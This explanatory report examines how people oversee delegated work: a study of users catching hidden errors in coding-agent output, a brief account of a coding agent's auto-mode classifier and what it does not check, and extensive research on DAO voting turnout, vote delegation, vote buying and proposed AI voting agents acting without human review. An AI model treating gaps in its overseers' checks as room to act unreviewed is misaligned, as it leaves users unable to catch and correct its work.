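In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, so laziness doesn't explain most of these misses. Often, though, their checks could not have exposed the error. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the error in 35 tasks, but in five of them they looked at it and didn't realise what it meant.

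Seeing the agent fail helped briefly. Participants fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only one of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the contrast is suggestive at best. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed everyone how their solutions had really performed, and success with hidden errors rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. Participants were no more likely to check than before, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may account for some of the gain.

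Programming skill mattered more than familiarity with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than people who rarely did, which doesn't fit well with the idea that experience teaches users when to step in. The tasks were short and the stakes were low, which one participant gave as his reason for not trying harder. Some errors were also much easier to find than others, with success ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on the billing task.

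Auto mode checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, so it isn't designed to catch errors like a billing function that ignores refunds. In the version Anthropic described, edits inside the project skipped the classifier because the user could review them later. She therefore still has to check the code herself, and may have a whole night's work to review in the morning.

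## Why do so few members of DAOs vote?

A member of a DAO can let a decision pass by doing nothing, whereas a programmer has to click something before her coding agent can continue. Most DAO members don't vote most of the time.

A DAO manages software or money by member vote instead of through a board and executives. Its founders write its rules into smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, which is a public ledger that no single party controls. Many of the largest DAOs run financial services, such as Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Aave and Compound, which arrange loans. *Future of Algorithmic Organization* (Sharma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 13,000 DAOs, with 11.1 million token holders and $24.5 billion in their treasuries.

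Members hold governance tokens, which usually carry one vote each, so someone with a thousand times as many tokens has a thousand times as many votes. Most of these tokens are for sale to anyone on the open market, much like company shares, and some also pay their holders part of the profits.

### From forum post to running code

At Uniswap, a proposal usually starts as a forum discussion and then goes to a free, non-binding poll on Snapshot, a voting site outside the blockchain. If the proposal seems popular, someone with at least 2.5 million tokens (0.25% of the supply) can put it to a formal vote on the blockchain, where each voter pays a transaction fee. Voting lasts seven days, and the result counts only if at least 4% of the token supply is used to vote, according to *Blockchain Governance* (Falk, Pathan and colleagues, 2024). The software carries out a successful proposal after a delay,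 which gives users who dislike the change time to withdraw their money.

*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 large DAOs, 24 of which hold their binding votes on the blockchain in this way. The other 24 vote on Snapshot, and nearly all of them rely on a few trusted people to carry out the result. Those people can block any approved proposal by not acting on it.

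DAOs are useful evidence because their members may decide almost anything, and anyone can look up how each wallet voted. Rossello, Balietti and colleagues (2026), in *Voters’ Preferences and the Willingness to Pay for Voting Rights*, chose to study them because proposals are frequent and cover many subjects. Aave's members, for example, vote on which assets to accept, how much risk to allow, how to spend the treasury and how voting itself should work. But designated administrators there have standing permission to adjust risk settings without a new vote each time, according to *Concentration in Governance Control Across Decentralised Finance Protocols* (2025). The voting records show wallets rather than people. One person may have several wallets, and an exchange may keep the tokens of thousands of customers in one.

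### Counting wallets or counting tokens

Turnout in the same DAO can look tiny or respectable depending on the unit of measurement. The table combines figures from Falk and colleagues with holder counts from *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2023). The last row comes from *Democracy for DAOs* (2025).

| | Uniswap | Compound |
|---|---|---|
| Wallets holding tokens, January 2023 | 368,193 | 208,049 |
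| Average voters per proposal, 2020 to 2022 | 773 | 72 |
| Voters as a share of those wallets | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Share of all tokens that voted, 2020 to 2022 | 4.6% | 7.7% |
| Share of active voting power that voted | 31.4% | 34% |

Active voting power leaves out most tokens because holders at Uniswap and Compound must assign their votes to a delegate, who can be themselves, before anyone can cast them. The last row therefore shows how often people vote once they have taken that step. The wallet figures understate involvement a little, because one delegate may be voting for many holders. An average quoted without its unit could refer to any of these measures, as with the 6.3% that *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) compares with 70 to 80% in traditional corporations.

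Turnout is also low at other DAOs. Over the same years, an average of 3.2% of Aave's tokens were used to vote on each proposal. At Lido, which earns interest on its users' cryptocurrency, the figure was 5.6%, and those tokens belonged to an average of 6.5 voters. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* covers 570 DAOs from July 2020 to September 2024 and finds a median of 28 voters per proposal. The mean was 363 because a few DAOs have far more voters than the rest. The clearest exception is a group of 14 DAOs on another blockchain, the Internet Computer. *Democracy for DAOs* found that a much larger share of voting power was used there than at Uniswap or Compound.

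Even if few members vote on any one proposal, many may vote over time. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) gives the example of Switzerland, where average turnout in a referendum is 45% but 80 to 90% of people vote at least once in four years. In most DAOs, participation is low even over time. *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* (2025) found that in the median DAO, 4.16% of members had ever voted or made a proposal on the blockchain. The count excluded Snapshot, where some of the other members may have voted. Smaller DAOs tended to have higher participation.

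### Does turnout fall as proposals multiply?

If decision overload kept people from voting, turnout should be lowest in the DAOs with the most proposals. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) counts every formal proposal in five DAOs up to June 19, 2025. Dividing votes by proposals gives an average of about 641 votes per proposal on Uniswap (87 proposals), 43 on Compound (393) and 31 on Nouns, an art collective (794). Aave had 743 proposals, but the paper gives no vote count for it.

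Relative to the size of each DAO, these figures do not suggest overload. Nouns had nine times as many proposals as Uniswap, but a larger share of the wallets holding its tokens voted. Nouns had issued only 1,634 tokens by September 2025, so it had at most 1,634 holders, and its 31 voters were at least 1.9% of them. Uniswap's 641 voters were about 0.2% of its holders.

*Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance* (Tchuente, 2026) is a fairer test because it follows the same DAOs over time. It compares the number of proposals in each quarter with the number of active voters, those who voted at least once that quarter, for 136 DAOs between 2020 and 2022. Up to about nine proposals a quarter, active voters grew slightly faster than proposals. Beyond that point, a 10% increase in proposals went with an increase of only about 6% in active voters. At that rate, doubling the proposals would go with about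 52% more active voters, and about a third more proposals per active voter.

Tchuente reads this as a sign that participation cannot keep up with the work, but warns that the estimates are not causal, since a quarter with many proposals may also be a quarter with a crisis. Slower growth in active voters could mean that members are tired, or that the same loyal members vote every time. If the same 100 people vote on every proposal, doubling the number of proposals from ten to twenty still leaves 100 active voters, even though turnout on each proposal has not changed. The study therefore shows that busy DAOs draw in fewer new voters per extra proposal, but not that turnout on each proposal falls.

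Nine proposals a quarter is also not much to read. At an hour each, they would take less than an hour a week. Someone who holds tokens in twenty such DAOs would have a much heavier load, about 180 proposals a quarter.

### Tokens that never reach the ballot

In many DAOs, most tokens could not have been used to vote, however interesting the proposal was. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined who could vote in 48 active DAOs that had large treasuries and that anyone could join, using blockchain data from September 1, 2025. Twelve let any holder vote. The other 36 require some form of registration, and in those an average of 21% of outstanding tokens were registered. (Outstanding tokens exclude those in the DAO's own treasury and those promised to staff or investors but not yet released.)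 Only four of the 36 had more than half of their outstanding tokens registered, and two of those four register holders automatically.

Registration sets an upper limit on turnout, but many registered tokens aren't used to vote. About 19% of Uniswap's tokens were registered. If 31% of those were used to vote, as in the earlier data, turnout would be about 6% of all tokens, close to the 4.6% that Falk and colleagues found.

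Exchanges account for some of the missing votes. Many people leave their tokens with the company that sold them. Shareholders who leave shares with a broker can often vote through it, but exchange customers generally cannot do the same. When Binance, the largest exchange, registered to vote at Uniswap in 2022, there was an outcry, and it withdrew, calling the registration a mistake. On average, Pahari and colleagues found more than 10% of outstanding tokens in the wallets of centralised exchanges, and another 3.5% in lending contracts and automated exchanges. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, these wallets held more tokens than all registered voters combined. Based on the averages, though, such holdings would account for only about a sixth of the unregistered tokens, or somewhat more, since the list of exchanges was incomplete.

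Fifteen DAOs ask more of voters by requiring them to lock up their tokens first. This protects the DAO from attackers who buy tokens, vote and sell at once. But to get the most votes and the largest share of profits, a holder has to lock her tokens for four years at Curve, Angle and Frax, and for one year at Balancer.

Many holders avoid this by handing their tokens to an intermediary. The intermediary locks the tokens permanently, takes a cut of the profits and gives the holder a substitute token that she can sell at any time. It also gets the votes. One intermediary, Convex, controls 53% of the voting power at Curve and 46% at Frax. StakeDAO has 57% at Angle, and Aura has 65% at Balancer. A holder who changes her mind cannot get her original tokens back from the intermediary. She has to sell the substitutes, often at a large discount.

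Pahari and colleagues also found that the top ten holders had more than half of the voting power in 39 of the 48 DAOs. Delegation, the subject of the next section, often concentrates power further.

### Which explanation fits?

The economist Anthony Downs gave the classic reason why voters stay uninformed. Learning about the issues takes effort, and one vote almost never changes the result, so ignorance can be rational. For a token holder, reading a proposal and voting pays only if

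*qsG* > *c*,

where *G* is what the right decision is worth to all holders together, *s* is her share of the tokens, *q* is the chance that her votes decide the result, and *c* is the cost of reading and voting.

Suppose a decision is worth $10 million to a DAO, and one member owns one in every 100,000 tokens. Her share of the gain is $100. If she has a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the vote, taking part is worth one cent to her. A member with a thousand times as many tokens would gain $100,000. If his chance of deciding the vote is also a thousand times higher, or one in ten, taking part is worth $10,000 to him. That is a million times what it is worth to her, although the proposal takes him no longer to read.

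The data fit this account. Feichtinger and colleagues found that turnout was typically higher when measured in voting power than in holders or delegates, so those with more voting power take part more. *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* (2024) cites research on ten DAOs in which people with more tokens voted more often. Cost matters too, since *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) found fewer votes on Aave, Compound and Uniswap when transaction fees were high. Uniswap's free polls attract more voters than its formal votes but fewer tokens, possibly because large holders skip non-binding polls. But fees cannot be the main obstacle, because the 570 DAOs with a median of 28 voters all used Snapshot, where voting is free.

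An attack on Compound in July 2024 shows the danger of leaving a vote to others. The attackers made the same kind of hostile proposal three times, and members cast fewer votes against it each time. Pahari and colleagues think that members expected the third to fail like the first two. In the last 34 minutes, the attackers cast 82% of the votes in favour, and the proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes out of more than a million. Each absent member could reasonably have thought that her own votes would make no difference, but a modest number of absent members would have defeated the proposal by voting against it. Compound has since given someone the power to veto proposals.

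Many holders may only want to make money from their tokens. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, adds that investors who diversify do so partly to avoid studying each project. The best evidence for the profit motive comes from the four DAOs where holders gave intermediaries about half of the votes or more in return for profits they could collect without locking up their tokens. These holders were paying attention to their holdings and chose income over votes. Exchange customers are weaker evidence, because some may not realise they have given up their votes.

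Concentrated ownership gives small holders another reason not to vote. In the 570 DAOs, the three largest voters cast about two-thirds of the votes on average. That figure is partly a result of low turnout, since the largest voters' share rises when small holders don't vote. Feichtinger and colleagues avoid this problem by counting tokens whether or not their holders voted. In January 2023, leaving out exchanges and smart contracts, 30 wallets owned more than half of Uniswap's tokens and 25 owned more than half of Compound's. Small holders therefore had good reason to think their votes would seldom matter. But large holders sometimes lose. For example, other voters overruled the investment firm a16z when it opposed a plan to extend Uniswap to another blockchain.

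Limited attention has the weakest support as an explanation for low turnout within a single DAO. A holder with too many proposals to read could still register once and vote on the few she cared about, but most tokens are never registered. Limited attention is a more convincing explanation for people with tokens in many DAOs. It also strengthens the other explanations, because a holder short of time will first skip the votes that are worth a cent to her.

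Some people try to vote and fail. On average, almost 30% of each day's votes at ENS, a DAO that manages internet names, came from wallets with no voting power. Feichtinger and colleagues suspect that these voters didn't know they had to assign their votes to themselves first. ENS had required people to choose a delegate when they claimed their free tokens, and about 60% of its holders were represented in an average vote, directly or through a delegate. So asking people a single question at the right moment can involve many who would never have sought out a vote themselves.

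### DAOs that stopped voting

In 2025 some DAOs suspended voting. In June, the team behind Jupiter, a cryptocurrency exchange service, announced that token holders could not propose or vote on changes until 2026. DL News' *Solana exchange Jupiter pauses DAO voting amid ‘breakdown in trust’* quotes Kash Dhanda, a team member, as saying, "The current DAO structure isn't working as intended." The Defiant's *Jupiter DAO Pauses Voting After Backlash Over Team's Voting Power* reports that he also complained of a cycle of fear and doubt that grew with every vote. Jup DAO (2025) said in its Q&A that changing the structure was much harder while votes were going on. The DAO continued to pay people for locking up their tokens, although they had nothing to vote on.

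Jupiter had resumed voting by February 2026, when holders cast more than 480 million votes on a plan to stop issuing new tokens, according to The Defiant's *Jupiter Cuts Token Emissions to Zero*. About 75% of the votes were in favour.

Scroll, which runs a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, halted new proposals in September 2025 after several of its DAO's leaders resigned. In a statement on September 11, reproduced by ForkLog, Scroll said that accepted proposals would go ahead. A week later, the team wrote that Scroll's growth required faster decisions "than current DAO processes allow", as quoted in The Block's *Scroll DAO Foundation to step back from daily operations* (2025). Under the new plan, the DAO would report to the Scroll Foundation, which would keep a veto. According to yyctrader's *Scroll Moves to Cut Security Council and Trim DAO as Struggles Mount*,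 Scroll later proposed to cut jobs in the DAO and dissolve its Security Council, and presented this as a way to save money.

Jupiter's team cited conflict as its reason for suspending votes, and Scroll's cited delay. Neither cited low turnout, but a DAO can have both problems even when most of its members ignore it. Unlike silent delegation, these suspensions were public. They also revealed that the teams could stop members from voting, which years of voting records had not shown.

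## Do delegates serve the people who lent them their votes?

A DAO member with no time for proposals can lend her votes to a delegate, who may be a person, a firm or an AI system. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works at Uniswap. A member has to lend all the votes in a wallet to one delegate, so to use several delegates she must first spread her tokens over several wallets. She still owns the tokens and can take the votes back at any time by paying a blockchain transaction fee. But the loan has no end date, so if she forgets about it, the delegate may still be voting for her years later.

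On the day she picks a delegate, she is delegating openly, like the lawyer's client. Replacing a delegate is far easier than replacing a lawyer, but noticing a reason to do so takes the attention she was trying to save.

### How often people change their delegate

The best count comes from Cardano, a blockchain whose holders lend their votes to registered representatives. Talmon and Elem (2026), in *Cardano's Voltaire Governance*, examined all 220,784 delegators on record between September 2024 and August 2025. Of these, 208,160 (94.3%) never switched representatives, although switching involved no fee or waiting period. Talmon and Elem conclude that representatives keep votes through inertia. Some of these holders may have been satisfied, and those who joined late had little time to change their minds. But many representatives stop working. By March 2026, only 551 of the 1,544 registered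 representatives were active.

No similar count seems to exist for the large DAOs on Ethereum, but totals in Messias and Ide allow a rough estimate. By June 2025, ENS token holders had set or changed a delegate 119,781 times, and the DAO had 114,467 delegations. Setting up each delegation accounts for one of those events, which leaves about 5,300 later changes, or one for every 22 delegations. At Uniswap, Bongaerts and colleagues found that delegations did not shift noticeably during votes. They compare choosing a delegate to appointing a company director.

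Large lenders may pay closer attention. According to *Lessons in Decentralized Governance*, a post on Cardano's forum, the investment firm a16z took back more than 20 million Uniswap votes in June 2025, and nine university-affiliated delegates lost voting power overnight.

### How much power a few delegates hold

Messias and Ide studied delegation in five DAOs and found that the Gini coefficient for voting power was above 0.94 throughout. The coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. A DAO would score 0.94 if 6% of its delegates shared all the votes equally and the rest had none. The figure is hard to interpret because anyone who registers a handful of tokens to vote with counts as a delegate, and thousands of delegates with very few votes push it up.

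Another measure, the Nakamoto coefficient, avoids this problem by counting how few delegates it takes to hold more than half of the votes. It was 13 at Compound, 16 at Uniswap and 1 at ENS.

Most of these "delegations" are not loans at all, because the records include people who assigned their votes to themselves.

| | Delegations | Share made to oneself | Most delegations to one delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
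| Uniswap | 49,635 | 92% | 454 |
| Compound | 15,052 | 83% | 344 |
| Aave | 6,259 | 77% | 357 |
| Nouns | 964 | 64% | 18 |
| ENS | 114,467 | 29% | 6,614 |

ENS's rule that people choose a delegate when claiming tokens probably explains its low share.

Counting votes gives a very different impression from counting delegations. Bongaerts and colleagues studied 84 wallets that had been among Uniswap's five largest voters at least once. Between September 2020 and April 2022, these wallets held an average of 128 million votes from other wallets and only 0.04 million of their own. Some of the borrowed votes may have come from wallets with the same owner. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022) found that Uniswap's second-largest delegate had received almost 12.8 million votes from a single address and had never voted.

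Messias and Ide argue that delegation makes inequality worse. Their figures support this better for Compound than for Uniswap. At Compound, 19 addresses owned half of the tokens and 13 delegates held half of the votes. At Uniswap, no more than eight addresses owned half of the tokens, so by this measure votes were spread more widely than ownership. Both comparisons are uncertain because the token count probably includes the DAO's treasury and other wallets that never vote.

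*DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) defends delegation. It treats all the holders who never vote as one large bloc because they behave the same way. If these non-voters lend their votes to several independent delegates, the bloc breaks up and the DAO becomes less centralised. The argument fails if most of them choose the same delegate. It also depends on treating non-voters as a bloc, although they have never agreed on anything.

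Concentration at Uniswap fell gradually over the period that Bongaerts and colleagues studied, but it was still high at the end. They measured it by adding up the squares of the delegates' shares of the vote, counting a16z and its affiliates as one delegate. Over the whole period, the largest voter cast an average of 46% of the votes on a proposal, and the two largest cast 65%.

### Who attracts votes

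Bongaerts and colleagues also asked which of the 84 wallets attracted votes from others. Wallets with more votes of their own attracted fewer. This surprised the researchers, who had expected people to trust delegates with money at stake. Their explanation is that lenders care about decentralisation and avoid large owners.

Wallets that had made a proposal had about 59 times as many borrowed votes as those that had not. The link was strongest for formal proposals. Bongaerts and colleagues take this as a sign that people reward a good record. But borrowed votes may also lead to proposals, because someone who had already borrowed the 2.5 million votes needed for a formal proposal was much more likely to be able to make one.

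Affiliates of a16z had thousands of times as many borrowed votes as other wallets, partly because most wallets had none on a typical day. The comparison is also close to circular, since the study took its list of affiliates from a16z's own page about lending out its votes. Bongaerts and colleagues suspect "window dressing", meaning that a16z appears to give power away but keeps control. In eleven formal votes in which a16z took part, an affiliate opposed it only once. But unaffiliated large voters agreed with one another about as often, so the agreement doesn't show that a16z was giving instructions.

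### Do delegates share their lenders' priorities?

Messias and Ide state in their abstract that delegations often don't match token holders' priorities. They matched forum users to wallets, then used language models to extract the interests of 391 people from their posts and sorted these people into groups, such as those concerned mainly with finance. But they don't report how often a lender and her delegate fell into different groups. That figure would be important evidence, though people who post in governance forums are probably unusual among token holders.

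The abstract also blames ranked lists. Tally, a website where people choose delegates, can sort them by voting power, by number of delegations or at random. Messias and Ide say the default is voting power. Research on online shops suggests that people favour whatever is near the top, so this default may well help large delegates grow larger. The paper did not test this by changing the order.

Trading records offer some indirect evidence of self-interest. *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations* (Cong, Rabetti and colleagues, 2024) found that people who manage proposals earned 9.5% more, after adjusting for the market, on tokens they traded before a proposal appeared than on those they traded shortly afterwards. The largest voters also bought tokens beforehand, apparently to gain votes, but made no significant short-term profit. Neither group consists only of delegates, so the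 study can't show how people use borrowed votes.

The most serious worry is delegate capture, in which someone uses lent votes for purposes the lenders did not choose and would not endorse. Two well-documented cases look like capture at first.

### Compound's Proposal 289

The hostile proposal that passed at the third attempt came from a large investor known as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys. In July 2024, they asked Compound for 499,000 of its tokens, worth about $24 million, to put for a year into goldCOMP, an investment product the group had created.

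The proposal, Compound's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024), stresses as a safeguard that the group could invest the money, or withdraw it from the investment, only with permission from Compound's members. But the proposal itself granted permission to invest, and the group would still have had to carry out any withdrawal that members later permitted.

The proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections*. Only 57 addresses voted, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*. Their votes still represented about 13% of Compound's ten million tokens, well above the average of 7.7% between 2020 and 2022. The high token turnout did not protect Compound, because much of it came from the attackers themselves.

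Haig reports in *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale Of Engineering Governance Attack* that five wallets had earlier delegated 228,000 tokens that came from the exchange Bybit. These votes were formally lent, but if the wallets belonged to the group or its allies, as critics believed, the lenders got exactly what they wanted. *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War* recounts that the first attempt had drawn 325,000 votes, 75,000 short of the minimum. Members said the group had bought large numbers of tokens on the open market. Humpy denied trying to steal anything, according to CoinDesk's *COMP Down 6.7% after Supposed 'Governance Attack' on Compound DAO* (2024).

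The two sides settled within days. Reynolds (2024) reports that Humpy agreed to withdraw the proposal in return for a plan to create a product that would pay 30% of Compound's market reserves each year to holders who locked up their tokens. The DAO would control the product. Compound's records list Proposal 289 as cancelled, so the $24 million stayed in the treasury.

On this evidence, the group behind the attack bought its voting power rather than capturing delegates. Nobody has shown that ordinary holders had lent their votes to delegates who then backed the proposal. Capturing delegates would have been cheaper because the group would not have had to buy the tokens.

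### Votes for sale at Arbitrum

Token holders delegate their votes to LobbyFi in return for a share of its income, and LobbyFi sells the combined votes one proposal at a time, at a fixed price or by auction. Colebrander and Nave's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* explains that holders can leave whenever they like, but LobbyFi's team decides which votes to sell and for how much. The team says it refuses to sell votes on harmful proposals and votes against them instead.

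LobbyFi's best-known sale was at Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. In March 2025, twelve candidates stood for three seats on a committee to oversee a new company working for the DAO. LobbyFi's *OpCo*, a forum post explaining the sale, valued a seat at about 66 ether in pay and bonus and offered the votes for 5 ether. A buyer called hitmonlee.eth paid this price, about $10,000, for 19.3 million votes, according to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*. The tokens behind the votes were worth more than $6.5 million. Even if LobbyFi had given the whole payment to the people who lent it those tokens, someone who had lent $1,000 worth would have received about $1.50.

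The votes went to Joseph Schiarizzi, who said he had not asked for them. The official record, Arbitrum DAO's *OpCo*, shows that he came fourth.

| Candidate | Votes (millions) |
|---|---|
| Patrick McCorry | 54.6 |
| A.J. Warner | 50.2 |
| Frisson | 40.7 |
| Joseph Schiarizzi | 26.3 |
| Pedro Breuer | 12.3 |

Without the purchase, Schiarizzi would have had about 7 million votes and come sixth, and even with it he was more than 14 million short of a seat. Voters used about 205 million votes in all, which was 64% of the 320 million that Dune's *Arbitrum DAO* counted as delegated that month, but only about 2% of all Arbitrum tokens. The three winners later appointed Breuer, who had come fifth, as an additional member, according to Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] Updating the OpCo Foundation's Operational Capability*.

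Many delegates opposed a ban on such sales. In *DAO Discussion*, a forum debate held after the election, several argued that a ban would drive sales out of sight, whereas LobbyFi had let everyone see what happened. Others thought that open sales would still damage trust in the DAO. One group suggested limiting how many votes any voter could give to a single candidate, pointing out that the purchase would have won a seat if there had been five seats.

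LobbyFi later sold votes in an election for Arbitrum's Security Council, which can make emergency changes to the network. The buyer was blockful, a firm that studies DAO security. blockful's *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security* announced the purchase and called it a stress test. A commenter put the price at 1.4 ether. Delegates who had held back some of their votes used them to push blockful out of the winning places. They could do so because blockful had told them about its purchase, and a real attacker would probably have kept quiet until it was too late.

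Colebrander and Nave considered the danger to Arbitrum limited because an attacker would need about 200 million votes to be fairly sure of success, while vote-selling platforms and lending markets together offered about 75 million.

The Arbitrum sale is closer to delegate capture than the Compound attack was, because the buyer used votes that other people had lent. Those people didn't choose Schiarizzi, and most had probably never heard of him. But they had delegated to a service that openly sold their votes. Unless they misunderstood this, they had agreed to let a stranger decide how their votes were used, and the sale was a purchase of power. The other members of the DAO never agreed to it, and they would have had to live with the result.

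Neither case shows that capture is rare. A delegate who quietly takes money for her vote leaves the same public record as one who votes honestly, and the blockchain does not record what the people who lent her their votes wanted. These two cases became public because one group was fighting openly for money and LobbyFi advertised its prices.

### When delegates can pass votes on

Liquid democracy lets delegates pass borrowed votes on to someone else, which Uniswap and Compound don't allow. If Ann lends her vote to Ben, and Ben passes it on to Carla along with his own, Carla casts all three votes, even though Ann may not know who Carla is.

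Germany's Pirate Party used delegated voting to settle policy online. Kling, Kunegis and colleagues analysed its records in *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015). Some members had collected so many votes that critics called them super-voters. They had great theoretical power over results, but they often voted with the majority and did not make full use of that power. Fritsch and colleagues found that delegates with many votes in DAOs also usually voted the same way as the wider community.

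This is reassuring about the risk that a few people will overrule everyone else, but it is weaker evidence that delegates serve their lenders. A lender who holds a minority view gets nothing from a delegate who always sides with the majority. Delegates may also be following the majority rather than judging for themselves. Messias and Ide cite research by Fang and colleagues, who found that receiving delegations made DAO voters more active but could also lead them to do this. Where a few delegates cast most of the votes, they will often be in the majority because their own votes created it.

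Delegation can lead to worse decisions even when every delegate is honest and well informed. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with a right answer, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If they all lend their votes to one expert who is right 80% of the time, the group's accuracy falls to 80%. If they spread their votes evenly over 13 such experts, each independent of the others, it rises to more than 99%.

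*Liquid Democracy* (Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, 2018) models voters who each know which of their acquaintances are better informed than they are. A rule determines whether each voter delegates and to whom, and it is "local" if it uses only this knowledge. The paper proves that no local rule can both clearly improve on direct voting in some social networks and, in large groups, never do noticeably worse in any.

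A voter can't see how many others have picked the same person, so a rule that makes people delegate often enough to help in one network will send too many votes to a well-known person in another. Kahng and colleagues showed that a rule can meet both goals if it limits how many votes one person collects, but someone then has to keep track of the totals. DAOs already publish these totals, so a holder could use them to avoid the largest delegates, but a list that puts those delegates first encourages holders to choose them. The theorem assumes that each question has a right answer, which suits a decision about software security better than one about how to share out profits.

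Real people also seem to delegate too much. In another paper titled *Liquid Democracy*, Campbell, Casella and colleagues (2022) report two experiments in which everyone in a group wanted the same outcome and could delegate to better-informed members. Participants knew how reliable the experts were in the first experiment, but had only a vague idea in the second, an online test of perception. In both, they delegated more than the researchers expected, and groups made worse decisions than when everyone had to vote or when members could abstain but not delegate. The delegates shared their lenders' goals and were better informed, but delegation left too few voters to cancel out one another's mistakes.

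## What changes when the delegate is an AI?

In the experiments by Campbell, Casella and colleagues, delegation did harm because it left too few people voting. Personal AI delegates might avoid that problem, since each member's agent would cast a separate vote.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, proposed such agents in a post on X on February 21, 2026. He wrote that DAOs face thousands of decisions in many fields, and that most people lack the time or skill to be experts in even one. He suggested using personal large language models (LLMs) "to solve the attention problem". An agent would infer a member's preferences from her writing, her conversations and what she told it directly, then vote on her behalf. If it was unsure how she would vote and judged the question important, it would ask her and supply the context she needed. Buterin contrasted this with ordinary delegation,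 in which supporters lose their influence once they have delegated their votes. In the same post, he called the idea of letting AI govern "dystopian".

Rodrigues (2026) reports in *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance* that the plan would also hide how each person voted. Members would use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, to show they were entitled to vote without revealing their wallets or their choices. Someone who paid a member for a vote could then not check how that member had voted.

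Delegating to an agent like this grants unusually broad standing permission, because it covers questions that nobody has thought of yet. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a pitch for a rival voting system, accepts Buterin's diagnosis but rejects delegating votes to AI. It proposes that people vote and express their values directly instead of having a machine interpret them. The objection has some force, since a member who never has to vote may never work out what she thinks. But BeTrueCore's own design, which nobody has built, would require seven decisions and up to two hours a day from each participant, when most DAO members don't make seven decisions a year.

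### From one shared agent to a digital twin

The NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, has talked of giving members "digital twins", agents that vote as they would. Its *AI Governance Product Roadmap* starts with a single delegate agent, planned for early 2026, that would vote according to automated evaluations of each proposal. The evaluations would first check whether a proposal was clear, complete and in line with NEAR's mission and current priorities. Members could later copy the agent and adapt it to their own views. The first version would apply the project's priorities, so members who disagreed with them would not yet have an agent that voted as they would. One commenter replied that it was too early to give an agent much voting power and suggested a limit.

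House of Stake, the body through which NEAR's token holders vote, later published a plan for April to December 2026 that does not mention AI delegates. In it, House of Stake reports that only 139 of the 425 addresses that had locked up tokens to vote had delegated to another address, and concludes that such holders tend to want direct influence. This somewhat supports BeTrueCore's view, although people who lock up tokens to vote are not typical.

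Other projects have gone further, at least as papers describe them. According to *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI*, agents on the UOMI Network already vote for token holders under rules set in advance. *QOC DAO* (2025) describes a design in which, at the last stage, agents simulate the views of different stakeholder groups, score the options and add up the scores. The total determines the DAO's decision, which no human reviews.

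### Learning from what people did before

A personal agent has to learn what its user wants, and it can start with her past decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this approach on a different kind of choice. About 200 people each answered 20 questions about whether they would let an imagined assistant share their data with tools such as a travel-booking service. The researchers then built a system to predict the answers. It combined a language model that was given some of a person's earlier decisions with a method that uses the answers of people who made similar decisions, as film recommendations do.

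The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. A program that always answered "share" would have been right 69.3% of the time, because people had agreed to share in that proportion of the test cases. With no record of a person's decisions, the system's accuracy was 66.9%, slightly lower than that program's. With a record of the person's decisions from one to four tasks, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

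This is a problem for Buterin's proposal, because the members who most need an agent have the shortest voting records, and many have never voted. The agent could learn from their private messages instead, but members are unlikely to have written to friends about subjects they have never thought about, such as interest-rate models. A short interview would probably help more.

A system may also learn people's mistakes from the record. The study included requests for data that the task didn't need, and nine in ten participants shared unnecessary data in at least 15% of requests. When participants wrongly believed the data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. A system that learns from such answers is counted as accurate when it repeats them. An agent trained on the three hundred approvals of the woman with the agents would predict her behaviour very accurately, but it would have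 learned to approve everything.

### Predicting a view on a new question

Researchers have tested digital twins mostly on surveys. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes two prominent attempts. Park and colleagues (2024) built agents from interviews and surveys of real people. The agents matched people's answers to new questions 86% as well as people matched their own answers when asked again. Toubia and colleagues (2025) built twins from more than 500 answers per person. These twins predicted 71.7% of new answers, or about 88% of the human benchmark, which implies that people repeated about 82% of their own answers. The twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers tested for.

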